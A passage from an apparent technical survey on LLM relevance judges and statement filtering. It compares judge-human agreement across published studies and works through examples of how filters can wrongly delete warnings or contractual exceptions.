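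Other scales explicitly include background information but rate it at different levels. In *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020), human graders used four labels for documents. The second lowest, "Topic", covers documents that give background without answering the query. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) uses a five-grade rubric for single medical facts and gives a 3 to accurate context that would not directly lead to a correct answer.

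In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical trainees graded the sentences of patient cases as high relevance, low relevance or irrelevant, with context and minor clues counted as low. Most of the models tested answered the questions more accurately when the researchers removed the low-relevance and irrelevant sentences together. This doesn't show that context can be cut from answers, because the sentences were part of the input to multiple-choice questions, where only the chosen option matters. A patient reading an answer may need to know when the advice doesn't apply.

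### A score that needs no judge

For answers based on retrieved documents, a program can calculate relevance from embeddings. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a formula from an earlier system, Conformal-RAG:

$$R(c) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{d \in D}\ \text{sim}(x,d)\cdot \text{sim}(c,d)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the statement, $D$ is the set of retrieved documents and sim is cosine similarity. For each document, the program multiplies its similarity to the question by its similarity to the statement, then keeps the largest product. Cosine similarity can be negative, so the formula has a floor of zero.

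Suppose the kettle answer came with three documents: a descaling guide, a shop page about kettles and a safety page about bleach. Their similarities to the question are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Each cell below shows the similarity between a statement and a document, multiplied by the document's similarity to the question. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Descaling guide (0.8) | Shop page (0.5) | Safety page (0.3) | R(c) |
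|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the vinegar and water and leave it for an hour. | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Kettles come in steel, glass and plastic. | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Check first that the kettle holds no bleach-based cleaner. | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the filter keeps the remark about materials and deletes the warning. The warning closely matches the safety page, but that page has little in common with the question. Even a word-for-word quotation from the page could score no more than 0.3 from it, because the similarity between a statement and a document is at most 1.

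The score takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to write a prompt. But it measures similarity to the retrieved text, not usefulness to the person asking. A statement can score high because it repeats the topic of a document that resembles the question. If the model adds a vital warning that no retrieved document mentions, the warning will score low.

Rehman and Yeh use the score to decide which statements to delete so that the evidence supports the ones that remain, not to judge whether statements are useful. To set the threshold, they have a model label statements as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and they count only "supported" as a success. An irrelevant statement and a false one therefore have the same effect on the threshold.

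The score also depends on which question the formula uses. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh apply the method to an agent, a model that decides whether to search again. Each document keeps its similarity to the query that first found it, which may be a follow-up query the agent wrote. If the agent had searched for the dangers of mixing vinegar with cleaning products, the safety page might have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.3. The bleach warning would then score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and be kept, but so would any tangent the agent had looked up.

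### How much depends on the wording

A judge's prompt defines relevance, and different people write that definition differently. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke gave the same guidelines to 15 human experts and 15 language models. Each wrote three prompts: one for yes/no labels, one for grades from 0 to 3 and one for choosing the better of two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. Three judges then applied them to search results that human assessors had already graded. The table gives the average kappa between judge and assessors for the yes/no and graded tasks.

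| Judge | Yes/no, model-written prompts | Yes/no, expert-written prompts | Grades, model-written prompts | Grades, expert-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.434 | 0.270 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.303 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.243 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

With yes/no labels, prompts written by models did better and gave more consistent results than prompts written by experts. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of kappa was about 0.05 across the model-written prompts and 0.31 across the expert-written ones, so two experts' prompts for the same task can evidently produce very different results.

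Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grading is more sensitive to wording than yes/no labelling. Their figures for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with that, since its graded results barely varied (a standard deviation of about 0.03). Their results show more clearly that the two small models hardly agreed with people when they had to give grades.

Part of the disagreement may come from how relevance was defined. For the yes/no task, Arabzadeh and Clarke counted the assessors' grades of 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant. If an expert's prompt counted loosely related background as relevant, a judge that followed it perfectly would still have matched these labels less often.

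UMBRELA, an existing grading prompt, did well with all three judges. It reproduces the method of Microsoft's Bing search engine and divides relevance into parts such as trustworthiness and fit with the user's intent. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that this leaves relevance less open to the model's interpretation, but they didn't test that explanation.

A prompt's wording can affect relevance scores even when the definition of relevance stays the same. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested eight recent judges on 3,498 query-passage pairs, keeping the scoring rubric fixed and varying the sentences around it from blunt to extremely deferential. For most judges, this changed kappa by at most about 0.02 on average. The main exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which became stricter at both extremes and gained about 0.05. One deferential paraphrase lowered Gemini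 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but two equally polite versions caused no comparable drop.

Zhang and Li argue that a prompt's tone mainly changes how strict a judge is, and has less effect on how well it tells good passages from bad ones. The judges' rankings of passages changed much less than their absolute scores. If a filter uses a fixed threshold, a change in strictness is enough to change which statements near the threshold the reader sees. The blunt prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone may not be the only cause.

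A developer can also give the judge a fuller account of what the user wants. In traditional tests of search engines, assessors receive a description of the information need and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant, but a language model often gets only the query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, had models write descriptions and narratives for two collections of web queries. Four judges marked 70.67% and 63.44% of the documents as relevant when they had only the query. When they had the descriptions and narratives as well, they marked 59.81% and 50.98%, closer to the human figures of 44.30% and 31.70%. Agreement among the judges, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for one collection and from 0.43 to 0.49 for the other.

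Agreement with people improved too, but mainly when the model that wrote the description had examples. Given only the query, one judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a kappa of 0.41 on the first collection and 0.39 on the second. With descriptions written from the query alone, its kappa was 0.37 and 0.40. It rose to 0.46 and 0.45 when the model writing the descriptions also received one passage that people had marked relevant and one they had marked irrelevant. On an older collection, the same judge reached 0.56 with full descriptions written by people and at best 0.44 with model-written replacements.

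A filter that receives a new question from a user usually has only the query and no labelled examples, which is the weakest of these positions. The documents in these experiments were search results, many of them plainly off topic, whereas most statements in an answer are at least on topic. The effect on strictness probably still applies, and in a filter fewer relevant labels mean more deletions. Whether those deletions are correct depends on the description. If a model expands the kettle question into "the user wants the steps for removing limescale", the bleach warning looks even less relevant than before, but it becomes part of the answer if the description says that the user wants to do it safely.

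## How far judges and people agree on relevance

The closest test of a relevance filter is *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025). They had a model split answers about contracts into statements, which they call Legal Data Points, and tag each one. Lawyers also tagged statements, so the study can compare the model's labels with the lawyers' labels, as well as the overall scores.

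### Tags on legal answers

A statement with a factual error gets the tag "incorrect". Among the rest, a statement that bears on the question is "correct" and one that doesn't is "irrelevant". The judge also writes down anything important that the answer left out and tags it "missing". If $C$, $W$, $I$ and $M$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing statements, the scores are

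$$\text{correctness} = \frac{C}{C+W}, \qquad P = \frac{C}{C+I}, \qquad R = \frac{C}{C+M}, \qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Only the precision $P$ measures surplus text. The relevance score combines $P$ with the recall $R$, so an answer with no irrelevant statements can still score badly if it leaves out needed content.

Enguehard and colleagues used about 1,000 question-answer pairs of their own, covering nine types of contract, and 170 based on LegalBench, a public legal benchmark, including 20 with answers they deliberately made wrong. Lawyers graded each answer for relevance on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, was the judge for LeMAJ and two DeepEval measures. "Same grade" in the table is the share of answers for which the score, rounded down to the nearest quarter point, equals the lawyers' grade.

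| Measure | Correlation, own contracts | Correlation, LegalBench | Same grade, own contracts | Same grade, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ relevance | 0.370 | 0.354 | 50% | 35% |
| DeepEval answer relevancy | 0.000 | 0.079 | 37% | 45% |
| DeepEval faithfulness | 0.053 | −0.130 | 48% | 41% |

On LegalBench, DeepEval's answer relevancy matched the lawyers' grade more often than LeMAJ did, but its scores had almost no correlation with theirs. It gave nearly every answer a near-perfect score, and 48.2% of the answers were fully relevant. Giving every answer full marks would have scored higher than all three measures in the last column.

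LeMAJ's correlation of 0.37 is also weak, accounting for about 14% of the variation in the lawyers' grades. The comparison also favours LeMAJ, because the lawyers considered critical omissions when grading relevance and DeepEval's formula can't detect those. Some of LeMAJ's lead may therefore come from its "missing" tags, which don't help decide what to delete.

The tags themselves are better evidence for a filter. On the reference set, the lawyers and two untrained models produced these totals:

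| | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 901 | 24 | 362 | 857 | 2,144 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 791 | 41 | 347 | 785 | 1,964 |
| Haiku, a smaller model | 1,229 | 0 | 177 | 445 | 1,851 |

Among statements not tagged "missing", the lawyers called 28% irrelevant, Sonnet 29% and Haiku 13%. Sonnet and the lawyers could have reached similar totals by picking different statements, so Enguehard and colleagues paired each of the model's statements with the lawyers' closest one and compared the tags. Sonnet's tags matched in 72% of cases, or 76% with an additional text-matching step. These figures cover all four tags, and 40% of the lawyers' tags were "missing", so they aren't accuracy rates for relevance.

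Agreement was much lower on the answers where a filter would have the most to remove. Enguehard and colleagues divided 150 LegalBench answers into 51 that LeMAJ had scored highly (no errors and a relevance of at least 0.85) and 99 others. LeMAJ's tags matched those of two reviewers 72% and 78% of the time in the high-scoring group, but 49% and 50% of the time in the other. Disagreements about what was missing may explain part of the drop, but the average figure is not a reliable guide for answers with a lot of surplus text.

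Of the 212 tagging errors reviewed, 90 occurred because the judge was too lenient about the level of detail, and another 34 because it had split a statement further than the lawyers had.

The lawyers also disagreed with one another. Two of them assessed the 150 LegalBench answers twice, once by grading whole answers and once by tagging statements already extracted from them. Tagging raised their agreement on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88, but their agreement on relevance only from 0.53 to 0.54. These figures appear to be shares of answers given the same score, which would mean that the lawyers differed on the relevance of almost half the answers. For 15 questions about outsourcing agreements, tagging lowered agreement on relevance from 0.47 to 0.27. By contrast, the two doctors who checked the SciConBench statements agreed on faithfulness about 96% of the time. Splitting an answer into statements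 seems to help experts agree on whether it is true, but they can still disagree about what it should include.

### Conditions tagged as irrelevant

In one of LeMAJ's published examples, the question is what a contract's payment terms are. The answer says that the terms depend on a schedule in another document, and that invoices are due within 45 days "unless otherwise specified on the applicable Order Form". The statements about the schedule and the 45 days are tagged "correct". The exception, rewritten as a statement that the order form may specify different terms, is tagged "irrelevant". A fourth statement, that late payment can lead to suspension of the service, is tagged "missing". Precision, recall and the relevance score are all 2/3.

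A score of 2/3 is defensible as a grade, but a filter that deleted the statement judged irrelevant would make the default deadline look like a rule without exceptions, and a customer whose order form allows 30 days would pay late. Splitting the sentence made this mistake easier, because the exception limits the deadline in the original sentence but reads like a remark about paperwork on its own. The rule of printing the whole sentence if the judge accepts any part of it would have kept the exception.

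Another example asks when a contract takes effect. The answer gives the date of signing, April 6, 1999, and adds that this appears to be the effective date, though the contract never defines the term. The addition is tagged "irrelevant", although it is the only part that mentions an effective date. Elsewhere in the examples, what seems to be the same contract also gives April 1 as its commencement date. A filtered answer would state April 6 without indicating that it was inferred.

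Enguehard and colleagues present both examples as illustrations of their method, not as mistakes. Either a model or a lawyer can do the tagging. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with people's relevance tags and still delete needed statements, because a statement tagged "irrelevant" is not always safe to delete.

### Judges that accept too much

In other tasks, recent models tend to judge more items relevant than people do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied chatbots that adapt their replies to what they know about the user. For 3,969 pairs of a request and a user attribute, such as "user is a Java developer", three people and five models judged whether the attribute should influence the reply. All used the same definition, under which an attribute is irrelevant only if the reply would be the same without it.

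Each person marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Average kappa was 0.426 among the people, 0.597 among the models, and 0.300 between people and models. The kappa among the people may be a little high, because the researchers chose the three annotators after a pilot in which their pairwise kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

The table shows approximately what each judge would do as a filter on 1,000 attributes, calculated from the judge's published precision, recall and accuracy. A majority of the annotators would call about 178 of these attributes relevant.

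| Judge | Relevant, kept | Relevant, deleted | Irrelevant, kept | Irrelevant, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 4 | 466 | 356 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 32 | 291 | 531 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 149 | 29 | 252 | 570 |
| Qwen3-4B | 168 | 10 | 460 | 362 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human labels | 120 | 58 | 76 | 746 |

The four untrained judges keep irrelevant statements far more often than they delete relevant ones. Rewording the prompt helped only slightly, but training on human labels raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 87%. Before training, it classified "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. After training, its explanation was that the attribute should not change a factual answer.

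The trained model is the best in the table by most measures, but training also made it stricter, so it deletes nearly six times as many relevant attributes as it did before. A developer choosing a judge by accuracy or kappa would pick this model, though it could be the worst of the five for a medical filter.

Zhang and colleagues also tested similarity scores without a judge. Embedding similarity reached an F1 of 0.384 and keyword matching 0.243, both below every model they tested. This is further reason to doubt the embedding-based relevance score described earlier, though Zhang and colleagues used a different formula and task.

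Most attributes of a person are irrelevant to a given request, whereas a model writes the statements in an answer to address the question. The generosity in judging attributes relevant probably carries over to statements to some extent, but the proportions in the table do not.

Language models that judge search results also tend to reject fewer passages than people do. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites a comparison over three years of test data in which UMBRELA, the Bing-style grading prompt, marked 14,961 passages as non-relevant and people marked 17,376. It also reports that when seven research groups labelled the same passages on a four-point scale, no group's kappa with people exceeded 0.45. Two people can reach a kappa above 0.5 on yes/no labels.

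Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *TRUE*, tried to improve agreement with a detailed rubric. They used a reasoning model to generate rules for each grade from 0 to 3 from labelled examples. The rules addressed intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. Llama models then applied them to passages from three collections. The table shows kappa between the Llama models and human assessors, first for all four grades and then for yes/no labels made by splitting the scale at different points.

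| Collection | Four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.456 | 0.274 |
| TREC DL 2020 | 0.219 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| LLMJudge | 0.197 | 0.321 | 0.386 | 0.238 |

The judge and people agreed least on yes/no labels that counted only the top grade as relevant. A filter that kept only top-graded statements would rely on that same distinction. These labels were again for search results, and the statements in a single answer are probably harder to tell apart.

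Older models were sometimes stricter than people. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 90% of the documents they had labelled non-relevant, but on only 47% of those they had labelled relevant. A filter with those error rates would delete more than half of what people considered relevant. Strictness varies with the model and prompt, so developers have to measure it for the judge they use.

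### Facts that an answer should contain

Researchers who evaluate search systems also use a label that is closer to "needed". They call a fact that a good answer should contain a nugget. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), assessors label a nugget "vital" if the answer needs it and "okay" if it is good to have but unnecessary. An older refinement combines several assessors' ratings into a graded score. This would suit a filter, because deleting a statement that half the assessors call vital is riskier than deleting one that none of them call vital.

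*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, judged which nuggets each answer contained, using answers to 56 questions. The table gives results for two sets of nuggets, one that a model drafted and the assessors edited, and one that the assessors wrote themselves.

| Nuggets | Checked by | Fully present | Partly present | Absent |
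|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Edited by assessors | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Written by assessors | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Written by assessors | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model was stricter than the assessors. It did give full credit less often, and for the edited nuggets it downgraded about a third of the facts that assessors had found fully present. But it also labeled fewer facts absent, so much of the difference is that it chose the middle label more often.

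When labeling importance, the model called nuggets vital more often than the assessors did. It labeled 66% of its own nuggets vital, compared with 61% of the edited nuggets for the same questions. For questions where assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, the figures were 70% and 59%. The comparison is loose because the lists contain different facts. Pradeep and colleagues add that another model or prompt might behave differently, and that they had no measure of how much assessors differ from one another.

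This result matters more for testing a filter than for running one, because checking whether an answer contains a fact is a different task from judging whether a statement helps. If GPT-4o checked a shortened answer for vital facts, it could mark a fact as missing when a person would still find it there.

### Good rankings from unreliable labels

Search researchers often accept judges with kappas this low because they mainly want to know which of several systems is best. They compare how the systems rank under the judge's labels and under human labels, usually with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pradeep and colleagues produced both nuggets and labels automatically and reached a tau of 0.89 against the assessors' labels for edited nuggets. Dewan and colleagues' rubric reached 0.85 to 0.92 with the larger Llama model on a standard ranking measure.

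The equation given earlier for correcting a judge's grades explains how this is possible. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of relevant statements and rejects 50% of irrelevant ones. If the true share of relevant statements in a system's answers is $\theta$, the judge will on average accept a share

$$p = 0.3\,\theta + 0.5.$$

Three systems with true shares of 50%, 60% and 80% get grades of 65%, 68% and 74%. All three grades are wrong, but they put the systems in the right order, so tau is 1. The order stays right for any judge that does better than chance, as long as its error rates are the same for every system and there are enough answers to average out the noise.

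If the same judge filters 100 statements from the middle system, 60 of them relevant, it deletes 20 irrelevant statements and 12 relevant ones. Kappa is 0.31, and more than a third of the deletions are wrong. Averaging doesn't help here, because each label determines whether one statement is kept.

Human labels can also disagree on individual documents but rank search systems similarly. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite two independent sets of human labels that had a kappa of only 0.52 but ranked systems with a tau of 0.90. They also found that GPT-4o's yes/no labels could not separate the best documents from acceptable ones in 77% of comparisons, but still ranked systems with a tau of 0.87 to 0.92.

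Judges and people agree less when scores are averaged over fewer answers. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked systems separately for each question, the average tau fell from 0.89 to 0.49. They consider their method inadequate for finding faults in individual answers, and a filter has to judge even smaller units, individual statements.

A judge can rank search systems better than another judge yet grade individual documents less accurately. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four experts and three models graded 812 pairs of a query and a Brazilian legal document from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2's grades were closest to the experts', with an average error of 0.46 to 0.48 points depending on the prompt, against 0.58 to 0.66 for the other two models. But on a measure that considers only how high the first relevant document appears, the other two ranked search systems better, with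 a tau of 0.94 against 0.83 to 0.85 for DeepSeek. A developer who used that tau to choose a judge for a filter would reject the model with the most accurate grades.

Agreement also depended on the type of measure. When Fernandes and colleagues scored systems by the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, tau was between 0.79 and 0.87 for all the models. This measure simply counts relevant and irrelevant documents, so it is more like a filter's decisions than the measures that reward good ordering.

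### Models that agree with one another

If three models give a statement the same label, it is tempting to trust the label. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often agree with one another more than they agree with people. The personalization study found this for user attributes, and Fernandes and colleagues found it for legal documents:

| Kappa | User attributes | Legal documents |
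|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.43 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Models with models | 0.60 | 0.63–0.91 |
| Models with people | 0.30 | 0.32–0.53 |

The range for models on legal documents includes a comparison of the same model under two different prompts, which accounts for the 0.91. Even so, the lowest agreement between models was higher than the highest between a model and a person. Every model also labeled fewer documents irrelevant than any expert did. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that models grading student essays also agreed with one another more than with people in nearly every comparison.

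A vote among several judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but it keeps the errors they share. Enguehard and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models trained on lawyers' tags matched the lawyers 85% of the time, compared with 84% for their best single trained model.

Models do not always agree with one another about irrelevant text. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three law students and three recent models rate legal analyses that GPT-5.4 had written about human rights cases. The criteria included conciseness, defined as containing no irrelevant information. The models' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, was 0.41 for comprehensiveness but only 0.08 for conciseness. On a five-point scale, Claude Opus 4.7 rated conciseness half a point lower than the students on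 average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it almost half a point higher.

Alpha among the students was 0.11 for conciseness, although 91% of their ratings were within a point of each other. Nearly all the ratings were high, which lowers alpha. Each model's ratings also correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.23 to 0.28. The study covers only 22 cases and the ratings are for whole analyses, but the students were asked directly about irrelevant content, and neither their ratings nor the models' were consistent.

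In other tasks, some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items and found that 27 reached a human level of agreement. The average kappa between people on these items was 0.80. Another nine judges gave scores that correlated strongly with people's but did not pass the kappa test. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges assessed proposed scientific laws for memorization, validity and structure. Their kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range found between individual experts.

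People agreed closely in both of those studies, which suggests that the criteria left less room for interpretation than "relevant" does. A judge can match people more easily when those people share a standard. For relevance, a developer may first have to decide whose standard the filter should follow.

A judge will usually agree more with a majority label than with any one person, because the majority smooths out individual quirks. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) avoids this effect by comparing OpenAI's o3 with single annotators on whether images found by a search matched their descriptions. The model's kappa with each annotator was 0.57 to 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. The model therefore agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with one another, though on a task where a person can check the answer by looking at the picture.

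## Recurring errors in relevance scores

Many of a judge's errors are systematic, so a developer can't reduce them by asking several times and averaging the answers, which only helps with random errors. A relevance label can depend on how long a text is, how certain it sounds, which words it shares with the question, and what the judge read just before it. Most of the experiments below used search results, so applying their findings to single statements is partly inference.

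### Inflated scores

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label the relevance of passages that people had already graded from 0 to 3. The passages came from two standard search collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, and the prompts were variants of UMBRELA. A label is overrated if it is higher than the human one and underrated if it is lower. The table shows the 2019 results for yes/no labels and for grades.

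| Judge | Yes/no: overrated | Yes/no: underrated | Grades: overrated | Grades: underrated | Kappa, yes/no | Kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 61.8% | 8.4% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 49.7% | 12.2% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 54.2% | 10.5% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

When the models had to give grades, they overrated about half of the passages or more. Most of these errors were small. The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3. A filter that deleted only statements graded 0 would therefore leave a lot of clutter in the answer.

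Deleting a statement only when the judge is confident would probably do little to separate wrong deletions from correct ones, because average confidence is similar for both. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the label it chose. On the 2019 collection, Qwen-3-8B's average confidence was 0.991 when it rejected a passage correctly and 0.986 when it did so wrongly. The widest gap for any of the models was 0.92 against 0.87.

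Yu and colleagues also had the models pick the better of two passages, then pick again with the order reversed. Depending on the model and collection, the two choices contradicted each other for 24% to 45% of pairs, and in about three-quarters of those cases confidence was above 0.95 both times. When the two choices agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. For a filter that labels one statement at a time, a developer could vary the prompt instead of the order and keep any statement that gets conflicting labels.

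### Leniency when most statements are relevant

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, tried to improve the labels by splitting relevance into four criteria, which a model grades from 0 to 3 in separate prompts:

- exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query
- topicality: whether it is about the same subject as the whole query
- coverage: how much of it deals with the query
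- contextual fit: whether it gives relevant background

A final prompt combines the four grades into one label. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the method ranked search systems almost exactly as human labels did (a tau of 0.95), but only 39% of its individual labels were correct. Of 4,412 labels, 1,009 were at least two grades away from the human label, and 92.2% of those were too lenient.

We can also use Farzi and Dietz's label counts to work out what the judge would do as a filter. In the next table, the 1,185 passages that people graded 2 or 3 count as relevant, and the other 3,227 count as irrelevant.

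| Grades the filter keeps | Relevant passages deleted | Irrelevant passages kept | Share of deletions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 53 (4%) | 2,265 (70%) | 5% |
| 2 and 3 | 151 (13%) | 1,612 (50%) | 9% |
| 3 only | 990 (84%) | 238 (7%) | 25% |

The figures in the last column look reassuring only because 73% of the passages were irrelevant. Most statements in an answer are probably relevant. If 80 of 100 statements are relevant and the judge has the error rates in the middle row, it deletes 10 irrelevant statements and 10 relevant ones, so half of its deletions are wrong.

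The same correction changes how to interpret the results of Yu and colleagues. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) reports that only 27% of the labelled passages in the 2019 collection were relevant, so the models had far more opportunities to overrate than to underrate. Larger models show a similar pattern. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 4,222 passages, about 33% of which people had marked as relevant.

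The next table shows the results of all three studies as error rates, applied to the same 100 statements. The figures are approximate, and those for Command-R+, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o come from the simplest prompt that Alaofi and colleagues used.

| Judge | Relevant passages rejected | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant statements deleted (of 80) | Irrelevant statements deleted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
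| Command-R+ | 1% | 77% | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 46% | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B, four criteria | 13% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14% | 52% | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 23% | 28% | 18 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 15% | 26 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 26% | 33 | 15 |

Of the models that Alaofi and colleagues tested, only Command-R+ and Claude 3 Opus would delete fewer relevant statements than irrelevant ones. GPT-4o agreed with people better than most of the models did, but it would delete about a third of the relevant statements. The error rate also depends on the prompt. GPT-4, an older model, rejected about 11% of relevant passages with the simplest prompt and about 37% when it had to explain its label.

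These error rates won't carry over exactly to statements in an answer. The human standard is also strict for this purpose, because a passage that is related to the query but doesn't answer it gets a 1 on the search scale, which counts as irrelevant here. A person would probably also give the bleach warning in the kettle answer a 1, so a lenient judge might keep context that a perfectly accurate one would delete.

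Farzi and Dietz's separate grades could help with such statements, but their sum would not. One version of the method sums the four grades and gives a label of 0 to totals of 4 or less. If the warning got a 3 for contextual fit, a 1 for topicality and 0 for the other two criteria, its total would be 4, so the filter would delete it. A developer could instead keep every statement with a high grade for contextual fit, though Farzi and Dietz did not test that rule.

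Mohtadi and Demartini grouped similar pairs of queries and passages, then examined the 20 queries for which agreement between models and people varied most between groups. The models often rejected passages that described or applied a term without defining it. For example, one query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation. People had marked passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP, two kinds of breathing support, as relevant, but models rejected them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 leaned towards missing relevant passages.

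Mohtadi and Demartini chose the most uneven queries, so their examples suggest which statements are at risk but not how common such rejections are. For example, if someone asks what an insurance term means, a similar judge could keep the definition and delete the sentence about which treatments the term covers.

### Short statements

A judge can be lenient on average and still too strict with certain kinds of text. Yu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to summarize and expand passages, and kept only the versions that the same model classified as having the same meaning. All four judges tended to give the summaries lower relevance labels than the originals. Expanding a passage tended to raise a low label but could reduce a high one. Switching between active and passive voice made no systematic difference.

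The expansion result is the weaker of the two because a label at either end of the scale can move in only one direction. Some summaries may also have lost details without the checking model detecting it, and a lower label would be correct for those.

Yu and colleagues shortened passages but did not test one-line statements, so applying their result to statement filtering is an inference. If the effect continues at shorter lengths, splitting an answer into statements would by itself lower their scores, and the shortest statements' scores would fall the most. For example, "Empty the kettle and rinse it twice" is a needed instruction, but on its own it doesn't show what it is for. Giving the judge the surrounding paragraph, as Jung and colleagues do, might help.

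Judges differ in whether they prefer longer text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models choose between whole answers, some of which contained extra text. Three models preferred the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the concise one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. But they saw both versions, while a judge that scores one statement at a time never compares the full answer with the shortened one.

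### Words shared with the question

Yu and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to meaning or to matching words. They added one sentence to the beginning of passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant. The table shows the three kinds of sentence they added for the query "do goldfish grow".

| Added sentence | Example, paraphrased | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the query in other words | These orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
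| Uses the query's words without answering | "Goldfish" and "grow" appear here as an example of word grouping. | Often higher than 0, though Qwen mostly stayed at 0 |
| Repeats the query | do goldfish grow | A 3 for most passages from Gemma; Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust |

Yu and colleagues' interpretation of the first row as a failure to recognize relevant meaning is only partly fair. The usual definition of a 2 includes passages like these, where the answer is hidden among other material, whereas a 1 means that the passage contains no answer. Gemma's results are clearer evidence of a problem because it gave similar labels to a real answer in different words and a meaningless sentence with the right words.

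Alaofi and colleagues generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random position. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o mostly avoided this error, but the models generally made more mistakes when the query appeared in a real passage on the wrong subject than in random words. In unaltered search results, the irrelevant passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted also contained more of the query's words (81% on average) than those it correctly rejected (71%).

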